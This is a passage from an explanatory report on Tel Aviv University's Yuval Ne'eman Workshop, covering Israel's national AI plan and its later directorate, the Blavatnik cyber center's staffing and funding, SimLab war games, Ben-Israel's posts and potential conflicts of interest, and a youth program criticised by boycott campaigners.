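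The word "Secured" in the name of the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems refers mainly to cyber security. Ben-Israel told The Jerusalem Post that people become more vulnerable to cyber attacks as they depend more on AI. The report's appendix on ethics and regulation covers safety in a broader sense, as one of six principles. The others are fairness, accountability (including the ability to explain a system's decisions), respect for human rights, the protection of data and computer systems, and a competitive market.

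The appendix recommends that regulators follow international standards, review rules regularly and use "sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision and looser rules. Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman developed this material into *Harnessing Innovation* (2020), a paper for CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI. Leehe Friedman had coordinated the initiative.

The main report favors lighter regulation, seeking the minimum that would be adequate so as to leave room for innovation. It also calls for the urgent removal of privacy and regulatory burdens on sharing health data. That call is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists privacy among the rights to protect. The report warns that people will avoid AI systems they do not trust, but it proposes no forum where citizens could influence how the state uses such systems.

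### What became of the AI plan

The first objections to a new directorate came from the initiative's own steering committee, where members from the Council for Higher Education, the Israel Innovation Authority and the finance ministry's budget department argued that the report had not explained why the government needed to intervene in this way. One opponent said that the agencies already worked together in Telem, a voluntary forum for research infrastructure whose members include MAFAT and the Innovation Authority, and that a new body would only conflict with them. Ben-Israel and Matania answered in the report that scattered spending without a national administration would be inefficient and miss its purpose.

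Politics also held up the plan. Israel held elections in April 2019, September 2019 and March 2020. Ben-Israel later recalled that Netanyahu had asked him to wait another month, until he had won the election, because approval without a budget would achieve nothing.

The comptroller blamed the delay mainly on the state. The National Security Council should have seen the plan through to a government discussion, but no authorized government forum discussed the recommendations or gave them a budget. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, from August 2026, describes the earlier plan as "discarded".

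Telem meanwhile appointed its own committee in February 2020 under Orna Berry, a former chief scientist of the economy ministry. Its report, available in English as the *Bery Report* (2023), acknowledges work by a sub-team of the initiative, so some of the earlier research carried over. Berry's committee proposed about half as much money, 5.3 billion shekels over five years, and left open who would manage the program.

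The government approved even this smaller plan only in stages. Resolution 212 of August 2021 provided about 550 million shekels for 2021–2023, of which agencies had committed only 40 percent by the end of the period. Resolution 173 of February 2023 allowed up to 500 million more. The agencies took over a year and a half to sign an agreement on this second phase, which the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) launched in September 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, Israel fell from fifth to ninth in the Tortoise index, which ranks countries in AI. The comptroller attributed the decline partly to the lack of a broad national program.

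In 2025 Netanyahu turned to Yaakov Nagel, the former MAFAT official who had spoken about ground robots at the workshop in 2009. Nagel's committee proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years and creating an AI directorate, which Ben-Israel and Matania had also proposed. The government approved the National AI Directorate on 25 September 2025, and the Prime Minister's Office appointed Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general, to lead it without a public tender, as Calcalist's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy* reported. Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* reported that the directorate had a budget of 120 million shekels for 2025–2026 and that the government had 120 days to approve a national plan. The government took almost nine months, approving the plan on 16 June 2026, as JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology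 powerhouse* reported.

By then, several of the proposals of 2020 had returned in some form:

| Proposal in the 2020 report | What the government had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10 billion shekels over five years | Approved about 1 billion in two phases; the AI Directorate's 2026 budget is 3 billion, according to Globes |
| AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office | Set one up in September 2025 |
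| National high-performance computing | Backed a small supercomputer, then set a target of 100,000 processors in June 2026 |
| AI and data lessons in schools | Left data literacy out of both phases; announced 30 hours a year for eighth and ninth graders in August 2026 |
| Framework for ethics and regulation | Had not approved the principles drafted by two ministries when the comptroller's audit ended in 2024 |

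It is unclear how much of this came from the initiative. Either Nagel's committee or the example of the Cyber Bureau could explain the choice of a directorate. When the government approved the 2026 plan, Netanyahu promised to repeat in AI what Israel had done "with cyber".

Evidence has since emerged for both sides of the old argument over a directorate. The comptroller concluded in 2024 that Israel's AI effort had suffered because no single body was in charge, as Ben-Israel and Matania had warned. In August 2026, however, industry sources told Globes that the AI Directorate and the Innovation Authority were pursuing separate quantum computers without coordinating, which is close to what the opponents had predicted. One source called the Directorate's program "a drop in the ocean" but added that it was starting small because its task was so large. On 9 November the Directorate launched an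 institute to work on nine national challenges, including health, education and an aging population, with five missions due within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026).

### The workshop's contribution and Ben-Israel's

The workshop's clearest contribution to the task forces was its staff. Its researchers wrote the space report, and one of them also coordinated the cyber task force and edited its report. The workshop had studied space policy since 2005 and developed courses on it for the Security Studies Program, so the space task force could draw on several years of research. There is less evidence that the workshop had studied cyber policy before the cyber task force began in 2010. It held its information warfare conference in April of that year, but no source connects the conference to the task force.

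The workshop's role in AI is harder to establish. The workshop's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (2020) calls the plan a "Workshop special report to the Prime Minister". The comptroller describes it as a state project with hundreds of outside volunteers and leaders appointed by the National Security Council. The workshop may well have helped coordinate and publish the plan, but most of the expertise came from elsewhere.

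Ben-Israel's standing probably mattered more than the workshop in winning the appointments. He had run MAFAT, and by the time of the cyber decision he headed the Space Agency and the research council. According to Globes, Netanyahu chose him and Matania for the AI task force because of their work on cyber security. By then, Matania's reputation rested mostly on his six years in government rather than his earlier research post at the workshop.

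## Where the workshop sits in the university, who runs it and who pays

The workshop is a small unit that shares its head and its director with the much larger Blavatnik ICRC. Some figures are available for the center's finances, but no budget for the workshop itself has turned up.

### Its place on campus

The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's postal address is the Naftali Building, home of the university's Faculty of Social Sciences. Its website is part of the university's site and its staff have university e-mail accounts, so it is almost certainly a unit of the university rather than a separate legal body. Its *About* page does not name the faculty or school it now belongs to.

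Ben-Israel later took senior posts in both bodies with which he launched the workshop. According to Blavatnik ICRC's *Management* page, he heads the Security Studies Program and is deputy director of the Hartog School. The page still lists him as chairman of the Israel Space Agency, a post he left in 2022, so the other two titles may also be out of date.

The Security Studies Program has also supplied the workshop with researchers. Five of the ten past and present researchers listed on the workshop's *Researchers* page hold a master's degree in security studies from Tel Aviv University.

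### The Blavatnik ICRC

Tel Aviv University opened the center in 2014 in cooperation with the National Cyber Bureau, and 40 of the university's researchers were to join it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *TAU establishes new center for Cyber Interdisciplinary research*. iHLS's *Tel Aviv University's New Cyber Center* put the starting budget at 10 million shekels, half from the government and half from the university.

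The businessman Len Blavatnik probably became involved slightly later, since iHLS did not mention him. On 10 September 2014 his family foundation announced a $20 million gift to the university for the cyber center, a drug discovery center, a computer science fund, a student film fund and a fund for recruiting faculty. The university's announcement, *The Blavatnik Family Foundation Announces $20 Million Gift to TAU* (2014), does not give the cyber center's share, but it includes a promise of 16 to 20 scholarships there. A few days later, Netanyahu attended the cyber center's launch under Blavatnik's name at the fourth annual cyber conference. The foundation later gave the university another $16 million, partly for the cyber center, according to the university's *Blavatnik Family Foundation announces $16 million grant to TAU*.

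The center mainly pays for research by others. It awards competitive grants to scholars in fields from computer science to law, and many of the results are technical. In one project, researchers from the center and the security company Imperva found a flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to load web pages. The flaw affected products from more than 100 vendors, according to Blavatnik ICRC's *2025 Impact Report*. The workshop's researchers write their own papers, mostly on policy.

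The center also does policy work, so the two bodies' roles overlap. For the World Bank, it developed a method of assessing how well whole economic sectors, such as health care or electricity, can withstand cyber attacks. At least two researchers, Daniel Cohen and Omree Wechsler, have posts at both.

Both also present Cyber Week as their own. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop calls it "the crown jewel of the Workshop's conferences", while the center's 2025 report calls the center "the home of Cyber Week" and does not mention the workshop. The Cyber Week 2023 program booklet lists both among the organizers. The same two people run both bodies, so the distinction may matter little in practice, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which body pays for the event or keeps any surplus.

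### Staff, researchers and papers

Gili Drob-Heistein, who has a master's degree in political communications from the university, runs the workshop from day to day. She was its executive director by June 2013 and has also managed the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center since 2014, according to the center. The workshop's *Our Team* page lists four other people: a director of operations and finance, a partnership development manager and two project managers.

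The workshop has six active researchers and a senior visiting researcher, and several of them have other jobs. Wechsler analyzes cyber threats for a large software company. Cohen heads a policy program at Reichman University, north of Tel Aviv. Ofir Barel, who leads the workshop's cyber and AI team, studies online information warfare and lectures to Israeli public diplomacy organizations. The visiting researcher, Liran Antebi, specializes in military robotics and AI and has worked with an international panel on guidelines for AI in weapons.

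Three fellows have looser ties to the workshop, according to its *Fellows* page. Deborah Housen-Couriel, the lawyer who spoke at the 2010 information warfare conference, co-chaired the cyber task force's committee on policy and regulation. Roey Tzezana studies how new technologies affect society. Ilan Scialom, a doctoral candidate, studies rivalry among the Israeli agencies responsible for cyber security, some of which Ben-Israel's proposals helped create.

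The workshop's publications include research papers, policy papers and conference reports. Some are short analyses of current events, such as Wechsler's "The April cyber attack on Israel's water facilities", about an attack in 2020. Wechsler's longer article on the idea of "civilian power" in national cyber strategies won a 2019 award for young authors from the Kosciuszko Institute, a Polish think tank. The website also links to a monthly cyber security report.

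*Cybersecurity in Israel*, a 2015 book by Ben-Israel and Lior Tabansky, is the fullest account of Israeli cyber policy by people close to the workshop. Tabansky heads research development at the Blavatnik ICRC, which describes the book as the first comprehensive insider analysis of the subject. Ben-Israel had helped make the policies he was writing about, so he knew them unusually well but also had an interest in presenting them favorably.

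### SimLab

The workshop also has a simulation laboratory, SimLab, where former officials act out an international crisis. It aims to help decision makers and recommend foreign and defense policies, according to iHLS's *Israel Hosts Major Cyber-War Simulation*. The first game took place in November 2013, according to the workshop's *SIMLAB* page. Haim Assa, who heads SimLab, spent three months designing the scenario.

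Wesley Clark, a retired American general and former NATO commander, played the president of the United States. Ami Ayalon, a reserve major general, was on the Israeli team, and Shabtai Shavit, a former head of the Mossad, represented Iran. Others played Russia, China, Hezbollah and al-Qaeda. In the first stage, al-Qaeda, stuck in Syria's civil war, tried to provoke a war between Hezbollah and Israel. In the second, Iran attacked American networks and made it look as if Israel had done it. The game ended with Russian forces in Syria to protect President Bashar al-Assad.

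Ben-Israel concluded that the main problem in cyber conflict was still finding out where an attack came from. Clark wanted governments to discuss how certain they must be before striking back, and asked whether an internet address in a hostile country would be enough. In the game, the Americans saw through Iran's trick because they did not believe Israel would attack them. They relied on trust in an ally rather than technical evidence, and a government tricked into suspecting a less friendly country could not have done the same.

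Russia did send forces to Syria to protect Assad in 2015, less than two years after the game, though not because of a faked cyber attack. One match isn't enough to judge whether SimLab can predict events. Israelis played Iran, Hezbollah and Russia, so the game is better evidence of how Israeli experts expected those three to behave.

SimLab ran another war game in March 2015. On 29 March 2022, about a month after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SimLab and the center organized a war game about that conflict. Ben-Israel and Assa wrote the scenario, which combined the conflict's military, economic, policy and cyber sides, according to Blavatnik ICRC's *Russia-Ukraine Simulation*. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop also invites outsiders to book a simulation.

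### Ben-Israel's other posts

Since founding the workshop, Ben-Israel has held several public posts and had business interests:

- He chaired the Israel Space Agency from 2005 until July 2022, when Dan Blumberg succeeded him.
- He sat in the Knesset for the centrist party Kadima from June 2007 to February 2009. He was next on the party's list when Shimon Peres gave up his seat to become president.
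- He became chairman of the National Council for Research and Development in 2010.
- He founded RAY TOP Technologies, a defense consultancy, in 2003. A biography from Lahav, the university's executive education center, lists him as its chief executive, as founder and chief executive of a sister company in Singapore, and as a partner in a firm called Cyber Security Group.

The Lahav biography also lists Ben-Israel as chairman of the Space Agency, so it probably dates from 2022 or earlier. He may have given up some of the business roles since then. The center's biography of him does not mention any of them.

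These posts probably helped the workshop attract speakers, since a foreign space agency, for example, had good reason to accept an invitation from the chairman of Israel's own. The posts also gave Ben-Israel a direct way to bring research to the government. According to Tel Aviv University (2014), the workshop had by then been sending reports to the prime minister, the defense minister and the chief of staff for twelve years.

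The clearest potential conflict of interest concerns the cyber center. Ben-Israel's task force had called for research centers. The Bureau, then headed by Matania, a former colleague at the workshop, later chose Tel Aviv University as the site of a national cyber center and promised major funding for five years. Ben-Israel became the director of the center, which received money under a policy he had helped to write.

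There is no evidence that anyone acted improperly. The Bureau also supported centers at other universities, and Tel Aviv, with its large computer science faculty, would have been a strong candidate anyway. A fair judgment would require knowing how the Bureau compared the candidates and whether Matania took part in the decision, but neither is known.

Ben-Israel's business roles raise a similar question, since a partner in a cyber security firm could gain from the industry support the task force proposed. But the Lahav biography does not give the date he joined the firm, so he may have joined after the task force finished.

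Ben-Israel turned 77 in July 2026. That summer, the websites of the workshop and the center listed him as the leader of each, and no news of a successor has turned up.

### Budgets, donors and sponsors

Little is known about how the workshop pays its staff and researchers. The university presumably covers some of the cost, since it provides the premises. The workshop employs a partnership development manager, which suggests that it also seeks outside money. According to the Cyber Week booklet, it runs a forum for senior executives to promote joint projects between the state and private companies. The forum and the SimLab bookings may bring in income, but no figures for either have been found. No donor or research contract specific to the workshop has been found either.

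Blavatnik ICRC's published funding figures are hard to reconcile. An older version of its *About Us* page, from 2018 or later, lists $8 million in research funding for 95 projects since 2014, or about $84,000 each. By August 2026 the page gave the total as "tens of millions of dollars", but the center's 2025 report counts just over 100 projects since its founding, six of them new that year. Either that count is very loose, the recent grants were far larger than the early ones, or the newer total includes other spending.

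The center has income besides grants from the state and Blavatnik. It does commissioned research for companies and institutions, and the university's Center for AI and Data Science shared the cost of the 2025 grants. Tel Aviv University also seeks public donations for scholarships, fellowships and conferences through *Support Cyber Research at TAU*.

Cyber Week relies partly on sponsors. The 2023 booklet lists them in eight ranks, from "distinguished benefactor" down to bronze, but does not give the price of each rank. Some companies were also prominent in the program. Team8, an investment firm, put on the opening event, and two of its partners, a former head of Unit 8200 and a former director of the US National Security Agency, spoke together in the main session. Their backgrounds would have made both natural choices for a cyber conference anyway, and it is unclear whether Team8 paid for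 its role.

### The youth program and the boycott campaign

In 2010 the workshop and Talpiot, which trains gifted recruits for military research and development, announced a joint program for high school students, with lectures, help with projects and a yearly seminar. The first seminar, "Science and Technology in the Service of Security", was to bring more than 500 outstanding students to the university to hear about space technology, radar and navigation. The speakers were to include Ben-Israel, officials from the defense and education ministries, the president of ELTA, the chief scientist of Rafael and a vice president of the arms company Elbit.

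Ben-Israel said the aim was to show students what the IDF and industry were doing and encourage them to study related fields. Yaakov Nagel of MAFAT hoped that Talpiot's existing work with schools would teach "love of science and technology, and love of the state". This event was by invitation only, although the workshop usually describes its events as part of a dialogue with the general public.

These details come from BRICUP's *Yuval Neeman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security for Youth* (2010), an English translation of the university's announcement. It dates the seminar to 12 October and the announcement's publication on an Israeli news site to 11 November. One of these dates must be wrong, because the announcement describes the seminar as upcoming. Because of the two-year gap in the workshop's archive, it is unclear whether a second seminar followed.

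BRICUP, the British Committee for the Universities of Palestine, campaigns for an academic boycott of Israel. It published the translation without comment, presumably because it thought the announcement damaging enough. Boycott campaigners generally argue that universities that work with the Israeli military share responsibility for what it does to Palestinians. A program that introduces schoolchildren to arms companies and military research would be an obvious example for them. Peli made a similar case about DefenseTech Week in a 2026 article in +972 Magazine.

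The university's leaders have presented such ties as a duty. At the launch of the cyber center in September 2014, weeks after a war in Gaza, university president Joseph Klafter called for stronger links between universities, government and business against cyber threats. He was not answering the boycott campaign, and cyber defense is easier to justify to critics than weapons because it also protects hospitals and banks. But the workshop's work goes well beyond cyber defense, and it advertises its links with the IDF and the arms industry. The university and its critics therefore agree that the ties exist, but not on whether the military mainly defends Israelis or oppresses Palestinians.
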